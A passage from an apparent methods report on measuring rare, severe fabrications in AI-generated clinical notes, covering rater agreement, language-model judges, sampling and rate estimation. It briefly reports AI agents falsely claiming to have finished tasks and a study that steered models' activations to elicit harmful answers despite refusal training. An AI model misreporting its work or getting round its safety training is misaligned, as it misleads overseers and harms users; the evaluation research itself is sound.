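PABAK and AC1 avoid the problem the critics describe, but they are nearly useless for judging whether raters agree on rare, dangerous errors, because they stay above 0.95 even when the raters disagree about every severe case. Positive agreement is the easiest measure to interpret, and an evaluator should report it with the four underlying counts so that readers can calculate other measures.

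The result is also fragile, because a difference of two shared flags in a thousand outputs can move kappa by about 0.2 in either direction. If the raters had shared 7 flags instead of 5, kappa would be 0.70, and if they had shared 3, it would be 0.29. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since two tired doctors may overlook the same false allergy line.

### Agreement on severity

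Raters can agree well on whether an error exists but poorly on how severe it is, or the reverse. Suppose two doctors each mark 36 of 1,000 claims as fabricated, and 30 of these are the same. Kappa for the existence of a fabrication is 0.83. When they grade the severity of the 30 shared claims, each calls 6 severe, but only 3 of these are the same. They agree on 24 of the 30 severity grades, or 80 percent, but kappa is only 0.38.

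If the evaluator instead calculates severity agreement over all 1,000 claims and counts everything else as "not severe", raw agreement rises to 99.4 percent and kappa to 0.50. Both figures rise only because she has added 970 claims that neither doctor considered severe; the doctors' grades are the same. Evaluators should therefore state which outputs a severity figure covers.

Published figures for agreement on severity alone are hard to find. Studies of medical output more often report how disagreements were settled than how often raters gave the same severity grade before adjudication. In earlier translation research, Freitag and colleagues dropped their critical level without measuring how much graders disagreed about it. A hospital can't tell that severity grades are reliable just from a study's use of two doctors and an adjudicator.

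Even the simpler judgment of whether a note contains an error depends heavily on who or what is checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of a set of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the automated reviewer may have flagged harmless wording, or both. The gap is too large for an evaluator to assume a clinician's verdict is correct without testing it.

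When a scale has more than two levels, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "minor" and "catastrophic" the same as one between neighbouring levels. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose nearby levels, which makes it useful for the scale as a whole. The evaluator should still report agreement on the top level separately, because a high weighted kappa can come entirely from agreement on the lower levels.

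### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing in known severe cases is one of the few remedies with good experimental support. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained the target. Adding 50 trials with feedback improved detection in the other trials, whether the added trials were spread through the task or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, and students spent about 8 percent longer on displays they judged empty.

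But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, planting more Ts mainly helped them find Ts. If the same is true of text, planting 50 false allergy lines might help raters notice allergy errors but do little to help them notice invented doses. The planted cases should therefore cover many kinds of severe fabrication, including ones the evaluator hasn't yet seen the model produce.

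Other studies found that showing people more targets increased false alarms. Chen and Howe describe a baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which bursts of trials with weapons in half the bags kept misses down during a long low-prevalence task but increased false alarms. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. Chen and Howe planted enough targets to raise the overall prevalence from 4 to 44 percent, and compared a single reader under these conditions with two readers and a reviewer. In their more realistic experiment, both hits and false alarms went up, and they found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets.

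Some extra false alarms are usually worth accepting to catch a severe fabrication, because a second reader can dismiss them. The cost of adding notes with severe fabrications depends on how common the evaluator wants them to seem. If 10 of 1,000 notes contain one, she needs to add 100 more such notes to raise the share to 10 percent. At the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid each doctor, that costs £500 per reader. Raising the share to 50 percent would take 980 extra notes and nearly double the cost of grading the original 1,000.

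The planted notes also let her measure each rater's sensitivity. If a rater flags 80 of the 100, his sensitivity is about 80 percent, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. She should also plant harmless errors that look alarming, to measure false positives and to keep raters from learning to treat every odd-looking note as severe. She has to remove all the planted notes before she calculates the prevalence.

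Blind double reading is more common, but the evidence for it is weaker. Two raters who each miss 30 percent of severe cases would both miss only 9 percent if their errors were independent, but raters tend to miss the same cases. If the second rater misses 80 percent of the cases that the first missed, the pair misses 24 percent of severe cases. Chen and Howe report that pairs in Wolfe's baggage study did no better than the better member alone, while Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Double reading also adds £5,000 to the cost of 1,000 notes at the same rate, excluding any adjudicator's fee. It is still worth doing on a sample, because agreement can't be measured without it.

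Forcing people to slow down doesn't seem to help much. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they had not looked at. A forced source check instead requires the rater to copy the transcript line that supports or contradicts each claim, or record that there isn't one. This should reduce errors from inattention because the rater has to find a line to copy it, but these search experiments did not test it. At 30 seconds per claim, a note with 20 claims takes 10 minutes, so 1,000 notes take about 167 hours. An evaluator with less money could require the check only for claims about medication, allergies and diagnoses, but she would miss dangerous errors elsewhere.

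Changing the question raters answer may also help. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, even if there was no target. The effect came back when another team then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target. A rater could similarly name the most dangerous claim in every note, which would make her consider each note properly. Someone would still have to decide which of the 1,000 chosen claims are severe, and only about 10 would be. But that person would judge 1,000 claims instead of searching through 20,000, and could spend the time saved checking each one against the transcript.

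Raters can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of crowds who labelled medical images, found that people still missed rare cases after the researchers combined their answers. When raters gave probabilities, the researchers could adjust the combined estimates to correct for the crowd's tendency to rate rare cases too low. In the condition where the feedback cases included the fewest positives, this adjustment reduced misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms near 3 percent. If the same rates held for 1,000 notes with 10 severe ones, the raters would find about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 30 harmless notes, so someone would have to review all 39 or so flagged notes before counting the severe ones.

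## Grading with language-model judges

Paying one doctor £5 a note to grade 10,000 notes would cost £50,000. Evaluators therefore often have people grade a few hundred outputs and a language model grade the rest. Boredom doesn't affect the model's grading, but the model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. When severe fabrications are rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

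### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the output and usually a rubric, meaning written grading instructions. It may also include the source material, or the judge may be able to use a search tool. The judge returns a grade, often with a short explanation.

*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) describes early language-model judges built at the travel company Expedia. The judges compared a source, such as a customer-service transcript, with a text based on it, and scored the text from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). Under the rubric, they checked whether the text's prices, names, adjectives and tone matched the source, and whether the text added outside knowledge. Two small models given this rubric failed in opposite ways. Llama 3.1 8B scored even faithful texts at 3 or below, while Claude 3 Haiku gave faithful texts nearly perfect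 scores but consistently failed to mark down invented ones. Newer models have replaced both, but evaluators still have to check for either tendency.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, describes other judges that choose the better of two outputs or assign a safety label. Choosing the better of two notes wouldn't help here, because both could be dangerous. For the consultation note, the prompt should include the transcript, the note, and the full definition of the top level with its anchor examples. It should also require the judge to quote each claim it flags and any relevant line of the transcript.

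### Why a judge misses a fabrication

A judge given only the note cannot catch the false allergy line, because "no known drug allergies" is a normal thing to write.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested judges on real and fabricated scientific bibliography entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 92 percent of the fabrications. It had the most trouble with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and with real papers listed with the wrong authors. Lack of evidence caused false alarms too. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of real papers in the main test and 76 percent in a set of newer papers, many of which came out after its training data ended.

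When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 97 percent of the fabrications, up from 84 percent without search, but it also flagged 48 percent of the real papers as fabricated. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers.

A judge can also have learned the same false information as the model it grades. If both have learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, the judge will accept an answer that recommends it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when it matched their own. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. A transcript reduces this risk for consultation notes, since the judge can look up what the patient said.

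Judges are also known to favor longer answers and fluent but weak reasoning, according to Li and colleagues. A judge can agree with human labels and still have such a bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), programs that looked only at surface form reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public collections, while random guessing between two answers would match about half. A judge that responded only to style could therefore look moderately accurate.

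The same study proposes a better test, in which the evaluator makes a small edit that changes the meaning and checks that the verdict changes, then makes an edit that preserves the meaning and checks that the verdict stays the same. For the consultation note, she could replace the false line with "allergic to penicillin", which the judge should not flag, and then with "NKDA", the usual abbreviation for no known drug allergies, which it should still flag.

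Judges also have trouble detecting when AI agents falsely claim to have finished a task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the strongest judge found only 13 percent of these false claims when it could flag a tenth of all cases, while random flagging would find about 10 percent. A small conventional classifier found 72 percent, although half of its flags were false alarms.

Language-model judges are better at finding fabrications than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Outside a test, a judge has no error-free copy to compare with, and deciding whether a single note contains an error is harder than ranking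 two versions.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose 10 of 10,000 notes contain a severe fabrication, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not severe | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

The judge catches 9 of the 10 severe notes, but only 9 of its 109 flags are right, a precision of about 8 percent. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence,

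precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would increase precision to only about 9 percent, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 15 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 9 in 10,000 harmless notes.

Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what the flags are for. If doctors review them, they read about 12 notes for each severe one they find, and the review costs £545 instead of £50,000. But if the evaluator reports the share of flagged notes as the severe rate, she gets 1.09 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of rule-breaking content, gives an approximate formula for this relative error:

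f/p − (1 − s + f) = 10 − 0.11 = 9.89

So the reported rate is nearly eleven times the true rate, almost entirely because of false positives. To avoid this, she can have doctors check the flagged notes and a random sample of the others, and base the rate on the severe cases they confirm.

Many judges have false-positive rates far above 1 percent. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians graded 840 model-written medical texts, many with deliberate errors. GPT-4o, since superseded, caught 83.5 percent of the texts that physicians considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 13.9 percent of the others. Nearly 90 percent of its flags were correct because more than half of the texts were unsafe. In the example, the same error rates would mean catching about 8 of the 10 severe notes and raising about 1,390 false alarms, a precision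 of 0.6 percent. The actual precision might be higher, because some of the texts counted as safe in the study contained minor planted errors, which ordinary notes might not have.

The judge with the highest precision may not be the best choice. The table applies the error rates from *HALLMARK* to 1,000 citations, 20 of which are fabricated. Kim and colleagues consider this share realistic for a conference. All three companies have since released newer models.

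| Judge | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |

Gemini has the highest precision but misses half of the fabrications. Switching to Claude adds about 12 false alarms for each extra fabrication caught. That would be worthwhile if the fabrications were fatal doses, but perhaps not if they were wrong page numbers.

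These error rates also change with the wording of the prompt and over time. When Kim and colleagues tried four wordings on 150 entries, each model's false-positive rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of the real papers in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's error rates with the exact prompt they will use, and measure them again during a long project.

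### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. Each of its language-model judges, which it calls evaluators, checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and returns a pass or fail with an explanation. Analysts review the failures and decide whether to change the product, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts.

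Over six months, the evaluators graded 2.5 million cases and failed about 140,000. A second model re-examined every failure and confirmed only about 8,400 of them, or 6 percent. The second model may have been too lenient, so the rest were not necessarily false alarms, but the disagreement shows that most of the failing verdicts depended on which model gave them. Separately, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 percent in one day. The company had to investigate before it could establish that the drop came from the change in measurement rather than a change in the product.

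The team then made three kinds of changes across 21 evaluators. It ran some judges up to five times on the same case and recorded a failure only if the case failed every run. It stopped as soon as the case passed, so harmless cases usually needed only one run. It also chose a model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.

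Finally, it rewrote most of the rubrics to set a stricter standard for failure. Ten evaluators now required the failure to be unambiguous, and six required it to dominate the response. Eleven had to judge the response as a whole, so a single checklist item could no longer fail it. For example, the old rubric for flattery failed a response with three phrases of excessive praise, while the new one required at least five and only failed the response if the praise also visibly crowded out the teaching.

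The team tested both versions on 2,482 invented requests, which it designed to be difficult and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The new version saves the analysts a great deal of work and also found more real failures. But the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so the results would probably be worse on new ones. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Five other evaluators, which checked whether responses followed instructions, still flagged 2 to 21 percent of cases, so the team left them out of the 21 evaluators. Nobody labelled the unflagged cases, so the team can't tell how many failures both versions missed.

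Most of the confirmed failures were also not severe, since 30 of the 43 were malformed or cut-off responses. The evaluator for incomplete answers raised another 20 flags, all listed as false positives in the paper's text. A table caption labels them as real failures, but counting them would bring the total above 43. The factual-accuracy evaluator flagged only one response, down from about 48, so the rise in overall precision provides almost no evidence about fabrications.

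Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but they believe the rubrics made the biggest difference. In an early trial with three evaluators for critical failures, going from one run to three without changing the rubric cut flags by only about 40 percent on average, so most of the flags came up in all three runs. Repetition removes random errors, but a judge that misreads the rubric usually does so in every run.

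### How much the 570 severe cases prove

The team prepared 570 severe cases, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, to check that the new evaluators still caught serious failures. In one case, a student mentions in an essay that she is thinking about hurting herself, and the AI comments only on the essay. After the changes, every evaluator caught all of its cases.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The team kept only cases that people considered unambiguous and that several language models agreed on, which removed the cases a judge would be most likely to miss. For critical evaluators, the team also rejected any set-up that missed even one of the evaluator's severe cases, so a perfect score on those cases was a condition of selection. Thirteen of the 21 evaluators had already caught everything before the changes, so the set was too easy to show any improvement in them.

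Some of the sets were also very small. If a judge's true sensitivity is *s* and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all 12 cases is *s*¹². The usual 95 percent lower bound is the value of *s* at which this chance falls to 2.5 percent:

s¹² = 0.025, so s = 0.735

A judge that misses a quarter of severe cases could therefore plausibly get a perfect score. With 79 cases and no misses, the lower bound is 95.4 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require 368 cases without a miss. Even then, the bound applies only to failures like the ones in the set, which were deliberately obvious.

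The set is particularly bad at showing how many cases a panel misses when its verdict must be unanimous. If one run catches a subtle case 90 percent of the time and the runs are independent, three runs all catch it only 73 percent of the time, and five runs only 59 percent. Runs of the same model are not independent, so the real drop is probably smaller. Obvious cases can't show this drop because every run gives them the same verdict. MagicSchool keeps split verdicts in a lower-priority list. For potentially fatal errors, an evaluator should have a person read the split verdicts too.

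Requiring a failure to be pervasive would be much more dangerous. If the false allergy line is the only incorrect claim among 20 in a consultation note, the failure isn't pervasive. A judge that followed the rubric perfectly would therefore pass the note, and so would every other run in the panel.

MagicSchool avoided this mistake by using the pervasiveness rule only for problems such as flattery, weak arguments and difficult vocabulary, where one instance does little harm. None of its four critical evaluators uses the rule. But the factual-accuracy evaluator has to judge the response as a whole, which could have a milder form of the same effect. For example, a chemistry lesson with one dangerous instruction might still seem accurate overall.

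The ambiguity rule also conflicts with the earlier proposal for AI scribes, which assigns borderline cases to the higher severity level. A rubric for severe fabrications should state that one such claim is enough to fail a note. The evaluator can instead reduce false alarms by requiring the judge to quote the transcript, which makes it harder to reject a claim the transcript supports. To test the rubric, she can insert one potentially fatal fabrication into each of several otherwise correct notes.

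### A consistent judge can be wrong

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations in speech recognition, which are transcribed words that nobody said. The researchers ran seven systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls, and professional annotators marked the hallucinations in 3,611 clips. Many were short phrases such as "thank you". The researchers had GPT-4o mini grade each hallucination five times as minor, moderate or severe, and they used the most common grade as the label.

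GPT-4o mini's five runs agreed well, with a kappa above 0.79. Barański and colleagues report that more than a quarter of hallucinations were severe for some systems and more than 38 percent for others. But they report no severity grades from people, so the kappa measures only how well GPT-4o mini agreed with itself. A judge that called every hallucination longer than three words severe would also agree with itself perfectly, even though length is a poor guide to harm.

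The study also tested GPT-4o mini on detecting whether a transcript contained a hallucination, a task that did have human labels. Although the model could see the correct text, only 30.1 percent of its flags were right, and it found only 62.6 percent of the hallucinations. Grading a hallucination that someone has already marked is a different task from detecting one, so the severity labels could still be sound, but their consistency is not evidence of that.

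Judge models usually agree with each other less often than a single model agrees with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge repeated its verdict about 86 percent of the time, while different judges agreed with each other about 76 percent of the time. An evaluator who only reruns the same judge will underestimate how much her results depend on which model she chose.

Agreement between model judges doesn't show that their scores are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators who scored legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other much more than the annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. That average is a noisy standard because the annotators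 agreed so little, so the weak correlations could be due to errors by the judges or by the annotators.

### Panels of different models

An evaluator might hope to cancel out errors by combining judges from several companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

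10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

A panel of ten provides about as much evidence as three or four independent judges. The correlation between judges was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence in a panel drawn from seven model families, which did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

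Majority votes can also hide a rare category. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians and a panel of three judges reviewed 95 simulated emergency consultations to see whether a model gave in to the patient. The panel agreed almost perfectly with both clinicians on that question, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But it never used the category "avoidance", which one clinician used for about 5 conversations and the other for about 10. A panel grading severity could likewise agree with doctors on nearly every note but never choose the top level.

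### Judges on graded scales

Language-model judges can come close to experts at detecting hallucinations. In *ClinHallu* (2026), which tested medical reasoning about images, kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.79 to 0.83 for three kinds of hallucination, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 between the two humans. Grading an error's severity seems to be harder.

Aali and colleagues asked physicians and models to place each medical text on one of four risk levels, from no risk to high risk. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Without extra training, the best model reached 54.5 percent on the four levels and 85.8 percent when the researchers merged them into safe and unsafe. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because guessing is right more often with two options than with four. But the physicians agreed well on the four levels (an alpha of 0.85), so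 disagreement among them probably explains little of the models' difficulty.

A written rubric seems to help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models graded the importance of facts from consultations and barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more facts. A clinician from outside the study then applied the rubric without seeing the earlier grades, matching 9 of 12 and differing by one level on the other three.

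When judges disagree with experts, they are often off by only one level. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge gave the same score as experts on a five-level scale 66.7 percent of the time and was within one level 98.5 percent of the time. This is accurate enough for comparing average scores but may not be for counting the worst errors, because a one-level mistake at the top of the scale records a fatal error as a serious one.

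The direction of such mistakes is hard to predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges tended to score below human raters, and suggests this may be partly because they tend to avoid the top levels. On a severity scale, the same tendency would make the worst errors look milder. But in the clinical-note study, models graded more severely with the rubric than without it.

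*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. However, the second panel scored only 30 cases, and the jury's correlation with the original experts on safety was only 0.52, so the jury may still be a poor substitute for them.

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. For the same reason, a judge should be checked separately at each level of a severity scale. Suppose experts grade 300 fabrications and place 6 at the top level. A judge that puts all 6 one level too low and grades the rest correctly would have 98 percent exact agreement and would never be more than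 one level off, but its sensitivity to catastrophic errors would be zero. The evaluator has to calculate sensitivity for the top level alone to detect this, and 6 cases are far too few to estimate it well.

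## Finding severe cases that a random sample seldom contains

An evaluator who wants to know how often a product makes potentially fatal errors has to find some. If 1 note in 10,000 contains such an error, a random sample of 1,000 notes will contain none about 90 percent of the time. A sample with none still sets an upper limit on the rate, but a useful limit requires so many notes that the evaluator will usually also search where severe errors are more likely, then adjust the estimated rate to account for that targeted search.

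### What a clean sample shows

Suppose she reads *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing severe. If the true rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean outputs, which would cost £150,000 at £5 a note for a single reader. (The limits for MagicSchool's judges in the previous section used 2.5 percent instead of 5, which would change the 3 to 3.7.)

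A clean sample may also fail to separate a good system from a worse one. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on writing code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test is insecure here because its running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically made no such mistake before or after extra training on secure code. By the rule of three, both versions fail less than about 0.15 percent of the time, so a sample of this size can't show whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm by direct counting that it had.

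The rule assumes that graders catch every severe case. If doctors miss 30 percent of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.7n), and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 43,000 notes. The rule also assumes that outputs are independent. Running a scribe 1,200 times on each of 25 transcripts would produce 30,000 notes but very little information about the next patient.

If an evaluator finds one severe case, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. An evaluator who planned on 30,000 clean outputs and found one severe case can report a limit of about 1.6 in 10,000. She shouldn't discard the sample and draw new ones until she gets a clean one, because even a poor system will eventually produce one. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit she wants to establish, will produce 30,000 clean outputs only about 22 percent of the time.

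Estimating the rate of severe cases takes far more outputs than showing that the rate is below some limit. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so an evaluator needs about 100 severe cases to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is a severe case, finding 100 means reading about a million outputs.

### A fall from four errors to one

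Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a change has worked. In the clinical-note study, Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt between Experiments 3 and 8 to request all important negations, require the model to always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and let it mark a problem's status as unknown. They found 4 major hallucinations in 25 notes with the old prompt and 1 in 25 notes with the new one, and reported this as a 75 percent reduction.

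If both prompts were equally good, each of the five errors would be equally likely to come from either one, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 12/32 = 37.5 percent

so the fall is very weak evidence that the new prompt is better. With only five errors, no result could have been convincing by the usual 5 percent standard, since even a split of 5 to 0 would happen by chance 6 percent of the time. The same calculation gives stronger results for two other comparisons in the study. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note.

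| Comparison | Counts | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations, Experiments 3 and 8 | 4 and 1 | 37.5% |
| Major omissions, Experiments 3 and 8 | 24 and 10 | 2.4% |
| Major hallucinations, Experiments 3 and 5 | 4 and 25 | 0.01% |

The study therefore gives good evidence that extracting facts first made hallucinations worse, and fair evidence that the new prompt reduced major omissions. These percentages are somewhat too low because one confused note can contain several errors, which makes uneven splits more common.

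Asgari and colleagues singled out Experiments 8 and 11 as the best performers of 18, but a prompt with the lowest error count among that many has probably also been lucky. Experiment 11 had no major omissions, yet by the rule of three, up to about 12 percent of its notes could still contain one. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small, which they accepted so they could compare more set-ups.

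If the rates had stayed the same in a larger sample of 100 notes per prompt, the counts would have been 16 and 4, and a split that uneven happens by chance only about 1 percent of the time. An evaluator could rerun the two most promising prompts on 100 new transcripts, which would also give results unaffected by any luck that led to those prompts being chosen.

### Reading the flagged outputs and some of the rest

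Two-stage sampling lets reviewers skip most of the output. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 notes, and a detector, such as a language-model judge or a simple keyword search, flags 1,000 of them. Doctors read all 1,000 and find 60 severe fabrications. An evaluator who stopped there would report a rate of 0.06 percent, which would be too low if the detector missed any.

So the doctors also read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged notes, and they find one severe case. Since they read one unflagged note in 99, that case stands for 99:

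estimated severe notes = 60 + 99 × 1 = 159

The estimated rate is 0.159 percent, and a single note accounts for 62 percent of it. The detector appears to have flagged only 60 of 159 severe notes, a sensitivity of 38 percent. The doctors read 2,000 notes instead of 100,000, which costs £10,000 per reader instead of £500,000.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on luck. If 99 severe notes really are hidden among the unflagged ones, the random sample could easily contain none or two:

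| Severe cases in the random 1,000 | Chance | Estimated severe notes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 60 | 0.060% |
| 1 | 37% | 159 | 0.159% |
| 2 | 18% | 258 | 0.258% |

With one case found, a 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 60 to 610. If the doctors had found none, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 297 hidden cases, about five times as many as the detector caught.

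A grading mistake in the random sample distorts the total just as much. If a doctor grades a harmless unflagged note as severe, the mistake adds 99 false cases to the total, whereas the same mistake with a flagged note adds one. A second doctor should therefore check every severe grade among the unflagged notes. Having two doctors read the whole unflagged sample independently would also help, because each severe case missed there removes 99 from the total.

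The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by using the detector's scores as well as its flags. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged notes scored just below the cutoff and contain 90 of the hidden cases, while the other 90,000 contain only 9. If the doctors read 500 notes from each group, each case they find represents 18 cases in the first group and 180 in the second. The standard error of the estimated number of hidden cases then falls from about 99 to about 57 for the same amount of reading. The evaluator won't know in advance where the hidden cases are, but even a mediocre detector should score more of them near the cutoff.

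Better detectors miss fewer severe notes, but evaluators still need to sample the notes that the detectors don't flag, which MagicSchool's team did not do.

### Errors that a test provokes

An evaluator can also write prompts designed to elicit fabrications. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the descriptions. The researchers tested six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

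The models did this in 50 to 82 percent of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. These figures are dated and are useful mainly as an example of the method.

They don't mean that models hallucinate in half of all consultations. They are conditional rates, which describe what happens once a false detail is in the prompt. The overall rate is

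P(severe) = P(trap) × P(severe | trap) + P(no trap) × P(severe | no trap)

where "trap" means that a real prompt contains a false detail of this kind. The test measures part of the second factor and nothing else. Suppose a model elaborates on 66 percent of false details, and 1 in 20 of these elaborations could kill someone. If 1 in 100 real records contains such a detail, this route produces 33 severe fabrications per 100,000 records. If only 1 in 10,000 does, it produces about one per 300,000. The clinic has to find out which is closer by examining its own records.

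The second half of the formula is missing. The consultation note contained a false allergy line even though the patient had told the doctor the truth, so it didn't take a planted detail to produce the error. A model could resist every planted detail and still write lines like that.

Provoked cases can also fall outside the definition of a fabrication. When a model only copies an invented test result from the patient's record, its source supports the output, just as it supports a note that repeats a dose the patient misremembered. The model has made something up if it goes on to explain what the result means for the patient's treatment. Omar and colleagues counted elaboration, which is the right choice here.

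Traps are still the quickest way to collect many errors of a known kind. An evaluator can use them to test whether a judge catches such errors, as MagicSchool did with its invented severe cases, or to compare two versions of a prompt. The test also needs some true but unusual details, because a prompt that makes the model question every detail would score very well on traps alone.

### Reweighting outputs from an altered model

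If the rate is 1 in 100,000 or lower, even two-stage sampling finds too few cases. Researchers have borrowed several methods for such rates from statistics and physics. They have not yet used any of them to measure how often a model writes fabrications of a given severity, but some methods come closer to this than others.

Importance sampling resembles setting a trap, except that the evaluator can calculate how much the trap distorted the rate. Suppose a scribe would write the false allergy line in 1 of 100,000 attempts at the same transcript. She alters the model so that it writes the line in 1 of 10 attempts, generates 1,000 notes and finds about 100 false lines. For each of these notes, she calculates the probability that the original model would have written it and divides by the probability that the altered model would. If every ratio is 1/10,000, her estimate is

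(100 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000

In practice the ratios vary, and one note with a large ratio can dominate the estimate, much as one unflagged note did above.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They tested five open-weight models on 313 requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The models' developers had trained them to refuse such requests. To make harmful answers more common, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. A separate model judged the answers.

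The work shows why one answer per request isn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

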